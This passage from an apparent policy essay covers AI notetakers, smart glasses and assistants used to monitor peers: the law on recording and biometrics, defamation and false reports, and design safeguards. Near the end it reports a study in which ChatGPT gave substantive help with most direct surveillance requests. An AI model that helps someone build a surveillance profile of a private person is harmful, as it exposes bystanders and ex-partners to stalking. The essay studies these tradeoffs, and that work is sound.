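Makers of these tools tend to leave notice and consent to their customers. Otter tells account holders to make sure they have the necessary permissions, O'Connell notes. Granola transcribes calls from the user's computer without joining the meeting. It leaves customers to work out what notice or consent they need, and its notices to other participants are off by default. The plaintiffs in a proposed class action that began on 30 July 2026 quote Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there."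 Granola says it doesn't save audio. O'Connell argues that this is no defence in California, because learning the contents of a call without consent is enough to break the law there.

In the other case Clifford Chance discusses, the recording may help the person with less power. Marathon Engineering dismissed Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, in an online meeting in February 2025. She then received a transcript from the notetaker Fireflies that included what her colleagues said after she left. According to the transcript, one hoped her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. She would probably never have known about the remark without the notetaker.

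The case also raises a question about consent, because someone who leaves a call is no longer taking part in it. If she leaves her notetaker running, her consent may not cover what it records next, in which case someone still on the call would need to have agreed. It is unclear whether staying on a call with a visible notetaker counts as agreement, particularly if everyone has forgotten about it.

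### Cameras that film beyond the home

In Europe, the law on private cameras depends largely on the GDPR's household exemption, which covers anything a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The leading case concerns František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner who put up a fixed camera after attacks on his home. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. When someone broke a window, the recording led the police to two suspects, and one of them challenged the legality of the recording.

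In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a camera that continuously films public space did not qualify for the household exemption in an earlier data protection law. The current law has the same exemption. The Court added that protecting one's family and property could be a legitimate reason to film, so householders can keep such a camera if they can justify it and follow data protection law.

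In Fairhurst v Woodard (2021), an English county court ruled on a dispute between neighbours over home cameras. Mary Fairhurst objected that Jon Woodard's Ring doorbell and other cameras recorded her. Judge Melissa Clarke accepted the doorbell's video because it caught Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past, but found that a camera covering her gate and parking spaces went too far. Clarke also ruled against the microphones, which could pick up conversations well beyond the range of the video, because Woodard could have deterred thieves by less intrusive means. She found that his conduct, which included misleading Fairhurst about the cameras, amounted to harassment. Other courts don't have to follow a county court's decision, but the distinction between filming people as they pass and recording distant conversations seems sensible.

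Both cases involved fixed cameras, and lawyers disagree about how far they apply to smart glasses. *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, by the German law firm Noerr, argues that the exemption should depend on why someone films rather than where, so a holiday video would be private even if strangers walk through it. Noerr reports that Sweden's regulator treats the glasses much like phones. Hamburg's regulator is far stricter, according to a report described in PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026). The regulator considers wearers responsible for their recordings of strangers, and holds that the exemption no longer applies at all if Meta can use the recordings to train AI, in which case the wearer and Meta would share responsibility. Meta turns this training on unless users object, so many wearers could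 be breaking the law without having changed a setting.

On 13 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out when the GDPR's household exemption covers people wearing smart glasses. Under its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), the exemption applies when a wearer shares a video only with a friend or relative, or uses the glasses for translation in a private setting. It does not apply when the wearer posts the video on a public account, or films for professional or political purposes. The wearer must then comply with the whole GDPR, including the duty to inform the people filmed. Even an exempt wearer may be breaking other laws, such as criminal law.

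The Board says that a private user's exemption does not extend to the companies involved. If a wearer asks the AI about the surroundings and the provider analyses an image with other people in it, the provider may be responsible for those people's data and should not rely on the wearer to inform them. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the Board as saying that consent obtained after a recording "would not be valid".

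The Board also warns that people may "suppress spontaneity" and conform because they think someone could be recording them. This closely resembles Penney's account of chilling effects, though the Board presents it only as a possibility and gives no measurements. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, notes that the statement is preliminary and doesn't bind any particular company.

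By the same reasoning, a European flatmate's search of her group chat is probably a household activity. Sending the results to the landlord is less clearly one, because the Board's examples of private sharing mention only friends and family. In either case, the company that runs the assistant would have to follow the GDPR.

### Faces and voices

Some laws set stricter rules for identifying people by physical traits such as their face or voice. Under a 2008 Illinois law, anyone who collects a face scan or voiceprint must first inform the person in writing and get their written consent. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The law covers individuals as well as companies, so a householder who turns on a camera's face recognition could in principle be liable to a courier whose face it scans. The householder could argue that the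 camera's maker collected the scan. Most lawsuits have been against companies, which have more money and many more scans.

A similar Texas law covers only those who capture biometric data for a commercial purpose, so it seems to exclude ordinary householders. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Ring still doesn't offer its Familiar Faces feature in Texas or Illinois, presumably because of its own legal risk. The feature's absence probably protects couriers in Illinois better than a right to sue hundreds of households would.

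Companies can often avoid these claims by getting consent when people sign up. A California judge dismissed a suit accusing Meta of capturing users' voiceprints because the plaintiff had agreed to its terms, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. Otter can't use that defence against Brewer, who never signed up. Bystanders may therefore have stronger claims than users, provided they find out someone recorded them.

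Biometric laws also don't cover every kind of identification. The agent that Lermen and colleagues used to identify Hacker News users worked from the users' writing rather than their faces or voices, so the Illinois law would not apply.

### Liability for reports

Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. AI summaries make falsity harder to judge because they can omit context. The summary "Priya talked about burning down the office" is literally true, but it gives a false impression if she was joking. Courts generally consider how an ordinary reader would understand a statement, so someone who sent that summary to the police could not safely rely on its literal truth.

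Harassment and stalking laws can apply to watching someone, even if the watcher tells nobody what they find. English law lists spying on someone and monitoring their email or internet use as examples of stalking. Prosecutors normally have to show a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two occasions. This requirement made sense when learning someone's habits took weeks of following them. A man could now learn as much by asking an AI assistant once to go through two years of his ex-girlfriend's location history, and a court might count that as one occasion.

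Legislators and courts also protect people who make reports. In many countries, someone who complains to an employer or the police has a defence against defamation claims unless they acted maliciously. American states give immunity to people who report suspected child abuse in good faith, and require some professionals, such as teachers, to report it. California used to protect even deliberately false reports to the police. Since 2021, it has not protected people who know their report is false or recklessly ignore whether it is true.

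It is hard to punish false reports without discouraging true ones, because honest people can't be sure they will be believed. In the earlier example, a woman harassed by her supervisor gains $5,000 if her employer acts but loses $1,100 by reporting him. A malicious colleague expects to get revenge worth $3,000 from a false report. The table shows how a $10,000 legal penalty for false reports would affect each of them, using invented probabilities of having to pay it.

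| Rule | Liar's expected penalty | Victim's expected penalty | Chance of action the victim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $0 | $0 | 22% |
| Penalty if a court doesn't believe the report | $6,000 (60% chance) | $1,500 (15% chance) | 52% |
| Penalty only if a court finds a deliberate lie | $4,000 (40% chance) | $200 (2% chance) | 26% |

Penalizing accusers who fail to prove their case deters liars, but it also silences many victims. Penalizing accusers found to have lied also deters liars and does victims much less harm, because a court is far less likely to find that an honest woman lied than that she failed to prove her case.

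Good-faith immunity suits a woman reporting her own harassment, because she knows what happened. It works less well for someone who forwards an AI assistant's list of flagged messages without reading the originals. That person may sincerely believe the list, and so be acting in good faith even if it is wrong. A recklessness test like California's would be better for such cases. Looking up ten messages takes a few minutes, and a court could reasonably expect an accuser to do that. The same test would add little burden for the victim, who can already vouch for her own account.

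Whistleblower laws go further by protecting people from retaliation, but they mostly cover workers, so they don't protect someone who reports a flatmate. An EU directive protects people who report certain breaches of EU law that they discover through their work, if they had reasonable grounds to think the information was true. It also protects them from liability for how they got the information, unless getting it was itself a crime. Secretly recording a private conversation is a crime in Germany, so an employee there who secretly records a manager admitting to fraud may lose this protection from liability. The same employee could safely report the admission from memory, but might not be believed.

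### Rules for users and duties for makers

A penalty has little effect on users who are unlikely to get caught. California lets people sue for $5,000 for each illegal recording. If one secret recording in 2,000 leads to a successful claim, the user's expected cost is $2.50 per recording. A company whose software illegally recorded 100,000 Californians could owe $500 million. Even a 1% chance of losing would justify spending up to $5 million to avoid the claim.

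People also have to know about a recording before they can complain. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports that 61% of adults in a study by HateAid, a German group that campaigns against Meta's glasses, did not recognise the light on the glasses as a recording signal. A woman filmed by a stranger on a train may never learn his name. Rules for users work better among people who know each other. Fairhurst knew whose cameras they were, and a colleague who uses a secret transcript in a dispute reveals that it exists, though one who only reads it will probably never face a claim.

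Campaigners and regulators have therefore focused on makers and sellers. On 26 November 2026, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands, Soares reports. The court expects to rule by 24 December. German consumer groups have sued Ray-Ban, arguing that the company didn't tell buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law. HateAid filed a criminal complaint in August against Meta and several retailers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany* (2026).

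In 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency banned a talking doll called Cayla as a concealed listening device. It left parents to disable the dolls they already owned, which was far easier than prosecuting the parents. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the agency sees no basis for banning smart glasses because it considers the recording light noticeable, but that Hamburg's regulator disagrees.

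The EU may also weaken makers' duties. Its member states support changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI. The European Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, but the member states' version removes it, so companies could sometimes continue despite an objection. Soares quotes Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, as saying this would diminish people's control over their data. The practical loss for bystanders may be small, since few of them know there is anything to object to.

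Even strict duties on manufacturers would not prevent some monitoring. If Meta stopped training AI on recordings of bystanders and fitted its glasses with a recording light that nobody could miss, a jealous husband could still wear them openly at dinner and question his wife about the footage afterwards. A stalking or harassment law might apply to him, but she would have to be willing to report him.

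## Product design and reporting procedures as safeguards

Laws mostly apply after someone has recorded or reported another person. A company that makes a monitoring tool can act earlier, and a landlord or manager who receives a report can ask where it came from before acting on it. But most safeguards protect people at only one step. For example, a recording light doesn't prevent a misleading summary, and a fair hearing comes too late to stop someone from filming a woman in a changing room.

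### Recording lights, defaults and consent

Camera glasses typically rely on a small light to tell bystanders that someone is filming. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested how often people notice a similar light on a laptop. While 98 people worked, the webcam unexpectedly recorded for ten seconds and a blue light came on beside it. Given a list of possible events afterwards, 45% said they had noticed the light during a task on the computer, but only 5% during a task on paper. Of the 44 who noticed it during the computer task, 20 didn't report that the webcam had been recording. In a follow-up experiment, symbols on the screen raised the rates to 93% for the computer task and 59% for the paper task, but glasses have no screen facing the bystander.

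A recording light on a stranger's glasses may be easier to notice during a long video, because it can blink throughout, and harder to notice from across a room. Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025) point out that people who are distracted or have limited vision can easily overlook small lights. Few studies have directly measured how often bystanders notice them. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the research, notes that a two-week diary study collected wearers' accounts of bystanders but did not measure how many bystanders noticed.

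*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 293 people in China as bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers of smart glasses. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers thought the recording light was enough, and 72% of the bystanders wanted a sound as well. The researchers then asked ten pairs, each consisting of a design researcher and an experienced wearer, to assess 12 possible safeguards. One wearer questioned the point of any warning ("I know, but can I stop it?"), and several participants disliked the idea of glasses that suddenly speak.

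The survey suggests that the main weakness of recording lights is that they don't give bystanders control over whether they are filmed or how the recording is shared. Bystanders and wearers disagreed most about asking permission first and about sharing the recording. The disagreement was greatest for filming among strangers at a gym, where bystanders wanted more control over sharing than wearers were willing to give, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Depending on the setting, 52 to 80% of bystanders said they would avoid the camera, and at most 13% said they would complain to someone in authority. The respondents were highly educated and were answering about imagined situations, but their answers make it doubtful that a better light would satisfy many people.

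Google announced safeguards for its glasses in November 2026, four weeks before they go on sale. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that sensors should detect a covered or damaged light and block the camera. Wearers must agree not to record people without permission or in sensitive places, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks this agreement. But Google would first have to learn of the violation, and bystanders often can't name the wearer. Pogorelec advises testing the protections before allowing the glasses in a sensitive room, because Google has so far described only how they are meant to work.

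When a wearer asks Google's assistant, Gemini, about the scene, the glasses are also meant to remove bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* explains that faces remain in the photos and videos the wearer saves. A wearer could therefore film someone with the recording light on, then give the video to a different assistant.

On Meta's newer glasses, the light stays off when the wearer is only asking the AI about the surroundings. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI request. That is plausible, but with the light off, bystanders can't tell when AI is analysing the scene. The problem could get worse, because Meta is reportedly testing glasses that would record audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, and its executives have discussed leaving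 the light off (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*).

Switching features off by default works better against carelessness than against deliberate monitoring. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 experiments on defaults and found that people were considerably more likely to end up with an option if it was the default, though the effect varied widely. If notetakers joined only the meetings their users picked, people like Carl would stop recording colleagues by accident. But anyone who wants to monitor colleagues and can find the setting can still turn the feature on.

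How well a consent prompt protects people depends on what happens to those who refuse. Microsoft Teams has a setting that asks everyone on a call for consent before including them in a recording. Until they agree, they can't speak, use their camera or share their screen, according to Microsoft's *Explicit Consent for recording and transcription in group calls and Meet Now* (2024). The setting was off by default. A newer option, described in Microsoft's *Configure mandatory participant consent before joining meetings* (2026), lets a company require people to accept its terms before they join. Both options give the company proof of consent, but an employee who needs to attend the meeting has little choice but to agree.

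Blanche (2026), in *Should your AI notetaker be in the room?*, argues that consent also requires "full confidence that opting out is acceptable". Blanche tells people at the start of a meeting which companies will handle their data, and offers to take notes by hand if anyone objects. This is harder in a large group. If each person has a 5% chance of objecting, a ten-person meeting has a 40% chance of at least one objection (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so either many meetings go unrecorded or somebody feels pressure to give in. The organiser could hide who objected by asking people privately beforehand and announcing only that there will be no recording.

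Teams can also keep out some notetakers that other people bring. By default, it holds any outside bot it detects in a lobby until the organiser admits it, according to Microsoft's *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization*. Teams misses some bots and occasionally mistakes people for them, according to the same page. Microsoft's *Admin policy to automatically block identified external meeting bots from joining meetings* (2026) describes an added option to block detected bots automatically. But Teams can't detect a notetaker such as Granola this way, because it transcribes the call from a participant's computer without sending a bot. Blocking visible notetakers could therefore lead some people to switch to ones their colleagues can't see.

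### Limits on what the software keeps and answers

Deleting records early limits what a newly suspicious person can search. In a flatmates' group chat with 200 messages a day, automatic deletion after 30 days would leave 6,000 messages to search instead of a year's 73,000. This protects the flatmates only if none of them has kept a copy. Early deletion also harms victims, since a woman who decides after six months to report her supervisor may need the earliest messages most. An app could reduce this harm by letting people keep messages sent only to them while it deletes group messages on schedule.

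Deleting a recording but keeping its summary is worse than keeping both, because any accusation in the summary remains while the evidence that could correct it is gone. Meta's experimental glasses would have a similar problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that neither Meta nor the wearer would have access to the raw audio and footage, but the wearer could still ask the AI what they had seen or heard. If the AI misquoted a friend, nobody could check. Software should therefore delete a summary no later than its source.

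Processing recordings on the user's device keeps them away from the company's staff and contractors, and from hackers who break into its servers. It does almost nothing to prevent peer monitoring, because the person doing the monitoring owns the device. It may even help a stalker, since the company can't notice a pattern of abusive requests that never reach it.

An assistant could also refuse to search a shared record by a person's name. It would answer "What did we decide about the rent?" but not "What has Leo said about me?" Microsoft has adopted a narrower rule for Copilot in Teams. Copilot declines requests in meeting chats to judge other participants or describe their emotions, and this block now covers every Teams user, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026). A manager can't use it to find out who seemed disloyal, for which a transcript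 is poor evidence. But the rule may not cover a request to list every deadline Ravi missed, and anyone who can copy the transcript can ask another assistant the blocked question.

A ban on searching by name would also block the woman who needs to find her supervisor's sixty messages. Allowing such searches only in one-to-one conversations would help her, because he wrote to her directly, and would still block the flatmate's search of the group chat. However, a victim of bullying in a group would have to find the messages by hand.

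Links from a summary to the original words help both the accused and an honest accuser. If "Priya talked about burning down the office" linked to the audio, starting 30 seconds before the remark, a reader could hear everyone laugh. A reader can also easily check whether anyone agreed to do a task listed in the summary. A link can't reveal what the summary left out, and it is useless to a reader who never opens it. Software could require users to open the original before forwarding a claim about a named person, which would take perhaps a minute per claim.

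Assistants can also refuse to build a profile of a private individual, but they don't do so reliably. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 direct requests for surveillance-related tasks, though the requests weren't a representative sample. Even an assistant that refused more reliably would have to guess why the user was asking. A woman checking whether her date has a violent past and a man looking for the ex who left him may ask for much the same information. Refusing both requests protects the ex but denies the woman information that could protect her.

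A rule against a whole capability is easier to enforce because no one has to judge the wearer's intentions. Pogorelec reports that Google's app store bans apps that use the glasses' camera to identify faces in real time, and Google told CNN that it has no plans to add face recognition itself. But a ban like this also rules out good uses, such as helping blind wearers.

### When software should send an alert

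The maker of a monitoring tool should first state which dangers trigger an alert and then decide how much evidence to require for each, because a false alarm about suicide is easier to justify than one about swearing.

Suppose an app checks 10,000 conversations a month, and 50 of them contain a serious threat of violence. The app scores each conversation and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. The table shows three thresholds, with invented but plausible error rates.

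| Threshold | Real threats flagged | Real threats missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
| Medium | 35 | 15 | 30 | 54% |
| High | 20 | 30 | 2 | 91% |

Raising the threshold from low to medium misses ten more threats but avoids 169 false alerts, about 17 for each extra threat missed. Raising it from medium to high misses another 15 threats and avoids only 28 more false alerts, about two for each extra threat missed. The low threshold is therefore best if missing a threat does more harm than 17 false alerts, and the high one is best if it does less harm than two. The low threshold may well be right if a false alert leads to a quiet conversation with a parent, but even the medium one may be too low if a false alert brings armed police to the door.

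A company that sells alerts may not balance false alerts against missed threats as its customers would. Customers see the false alerts and may cancel their subscriptions over them, but they often never learn about the missed threats. Yet one missed threat that ends in a death could ruin the company. If the company published both error rates, measured on conversations that outsiders chose, parents and schools could judge the balance for themselves.

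Telling the monitored person about an alert gives them a chance to explain it. OpenAI's Trusted Contact notifies the user before it messages the contact. This suits self-harm cases because both people want the user to be safe. In cases of grooming or fraud, an early warning would let the offender delete messages or threaten the victim, so the software could delay the notice until someone has saved the evidence, with a fixed limit so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

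Showing both people the same record also lets the person being watched correct a wrong speaker label, and they no longer have to guess how much the watcher knows. Blanche offers colleagues a copy of the notes partly so they can check them for accuracy. But showing an abusive partner the log his victim has been keeping would be dangerous.

### What should happen to a report

Organisations have good reason to make reporting easy. The accountants Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal whistleblowing systems at American companies and found in 2020 that companies whose staff used these systems more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements. Well-run companies may attract more reports, so the systems may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding suggests that managers shouldn't treat a rise in reports as a sign of trouble.

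Copyright complaints are a better guide to what happens when software writes the reports. Under a 1998 American law, copyright owners can ask websites to remove material, and many now use software to find it and send the requests. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million requests, most of them to Google's search engine. They reported in 2016 that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In about 4%, the material didn't match the work the owner said it copied.

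That law already contains several of the safeguards people propose for AI-assisted reports. The accused can object, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents a claim may have to pay damages. But few people objected, and lawsuits for damages rarely succeed because it is hard to prove that the sender knew the claim was false. A company that never looks at what its software sends can truthfully say it didn't know. Recipients of AI-assisted reports should therefore ask whether the sender checked the originals, which is much easier to establish than whether the sender lied.

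A landlord who receives ten messages from a flatmate's AI assistant could ask her for the full chat from the days she wrote about. Honest accusers can supply this in a few minutes. The request also restores some of the effort that AI removed from reporting, which should discourage people from forwarding flags they haven't read. Since screenshots are easy to fake, the landlord could compare her copy with another flatmate's. But whoever handles a report shouldn't demand recordings from someone who has none. A woman reporting what her supervisor said in a lift can offer only her own account, and requiring a transcript would reward people for recording everyone.

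A person should read the evidence before anyone imposes a penalty, preferably before reading the AI summary. In a flight-simulator experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with an imperfect automated aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than people without an aid did. A reviewer who first reads "possible harassment" in a summary may likewise look only for signs of harassment. At 20 minutes each, reading the complaints office's 129 monthly reports would take 43 hours, so the office would need either more staff or a way to turn away reports without originals.

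The accused should see the evidence and have time to answer. Ravi could then show that Carl sent him the specifications three weeks late, which no reviewer would learn from the transcript of that call. Explanations may also improve behaviour when the accusation is true. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues studied 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have later posts removed. Moderators chose when to explain, so part of the difference may be due to other features of the communities that give reasons.

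Recipients can discourage bad reports without taking anyone to court. EU law, for example, requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit plainly unfounded complaints, then temporarily stop processing their complaints. This works on someone who reports often from one account, but it has little effect on a flatmate who makes a single false report. The landlord would need a stronger penalty for that. People who checked the originals and were honestly mistaken should face no penalty.

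Limits on how a record may be used can make people more willing to speak. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others about safety problems, including their own mistakes. It removes names, and the aviation regulator generally agrees not to use the reports to punish people, except for accidents and crimes. The system has received more than two million reports. A team could similarly agree that meeting transcripts are for checking decisions and can't appear in performance reviews. The pilots have better protection, though, because NASA keeps their names from the regulator. A manager who has read an employee's remark about a colleague can't forget it, and can easily find another reason to give that colleague a poor review.

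### Protecting accusers and the accused

The hardest question is how much to tell the accused. Secrecy protects victims and whistleblowers from retaliation, but the accused can't answer evidence they haven't seen. Withholding only the accuser's name often doesn't help, because the evidence reveals who made the accusation.

Full anonymity also encourages liars. Suppose, as before, that a harassed employee gains $5,000 if her employer acts and loses $1,100 by reporting. A liar has the same cost but gains only revenge, which he values at $3,000, if the employer acts. If the employer acts on 30% of signed reports, reporting is worth $400 on average to the harassed employee (0.3 × $5,000 − $1,100) and −$200 to the liar, so only she reports. Suppose anonymity cuts the cost to $300 for both, but the employer acts on only 15% of anonymous reports because it can't question the sender. Reporting is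 then worth $450 to her and $150 to the liar, so both report.

It is usually better to let an investigator know who made the report but keep the name from the accused for as long as possible. The investigator can then ask questions and penalise a deliberate lie. Suppose this arrangement keeps the cost at $300 and the employer again acts on 30% of reports. An expected penalty of $700 for lying would deter the liar, whose report would otherwise be worth $600. But the victim has to trust the investigator, which is difficult if the investigator works for the victim's supervisor.

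Before telling the accused anything, the investigator can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the complainant, such as expense records or other people's messages. How much the employer discloses should then depend on the penalty. A manager can quietly move two people to different shifts without revealing who complained. Before dismissing someone, the employer should show him the evidence, even if this identifies the complainant, and should protect her from retaliation. Some victims will withdraw their complaints at that point, and some guilty people will keep their jobs as a result. The alternative is to dismiss people on evidence they can't challenge, including transcripts that misquote them.

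A reporting system can also hold a report until somebody else accuses the same person. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic called this an "information escrow" in 2012, and a nonprofit called Callisto built a version for sexual assault on American campuses. A victim records what happened and who did it, and the system acts only if another victim names the same person, so neither has to come forward alone. The method doesn't help if the attacker has no other victims or the others stay silent. AI could also weaken it, because two people who run similar software on the same chat may submit the same mistake, which would look like two independent accusations.

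### Safeguards that a rival product can omit

The person who wants to monitor usually chooses the tool, so a safeguard that frustrates them gives them a reason to choose another.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | What happens if a rival omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording light | Maker | A determined watcher buys the rival's glasses |
| Monitoring off by default | Maker | It still prevents accidental monitoring by the maker's own customers |
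| Consent prompt in a meeting | Employer or host | A notetaker on one person's computer can avoid it |
| Short retention | Maker, and everyone with a copy | One longer-lasting copy defeats it |
| Refusal or no search by name | Maker | The watcher pastes the record into another assistant |
| High alert threshold | Maker | Anxious parents may prefer an app that sends more alerts |
| Original evidence and a right to answer | Recipient of the report | It works as before |

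Defaults work fairly well because people who monitor by accident have no reason to switch products, but refusals work badly because switching takes a minute. The twelve safeguards that Wang and colleagues tested have the same problem. Both groups in the study gave the highest privacy score to glasses that switch themselves off in places such as changing rooms, but those glasses don't protect anyone from a person wearing a different brand. Google is researching location limits, and one of its managers told CNN that a wearer might get around them by putting the phone in airplane mode. Help Net Security's *What if your face could say "don't record me"?* describes cameras that blur a bystander who swipes a hand across their face. The gesture worked almost perfectly at one to two metres, but only on cameras programmed to respond to it.

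Makers may still adopt common rules if they would lose sales without them. A cruise line or court that can't tell one pair of smart glasses from another will ban them all, so each company suffers from its rivals' bad reputation. Restrictions are also spreading in Australia, Europe and the United States (Kimery, 2026, *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*). These bans and restrictions give large makers a reason to support a standard that binds every company. The threat of bans puts much less pressure on makers of assistants that read text, because venues can't see what someone does with a chat log at home.

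The recipient's procedures don't depend on which tool the watcher used. A landlord can refuse to act on a summary whether it came from ChatGPT or from software with no safeguards. But the watcher can choose another recipient. If a personnel department asks for originals, an impatient accuser can post the summary online, where few readers will ask for them. The department will then receive complaints from people who read the post, and it can ask them for originals too. It has a financial reason to do so, as Austin Peay State University's payout to Darren Michael shows.
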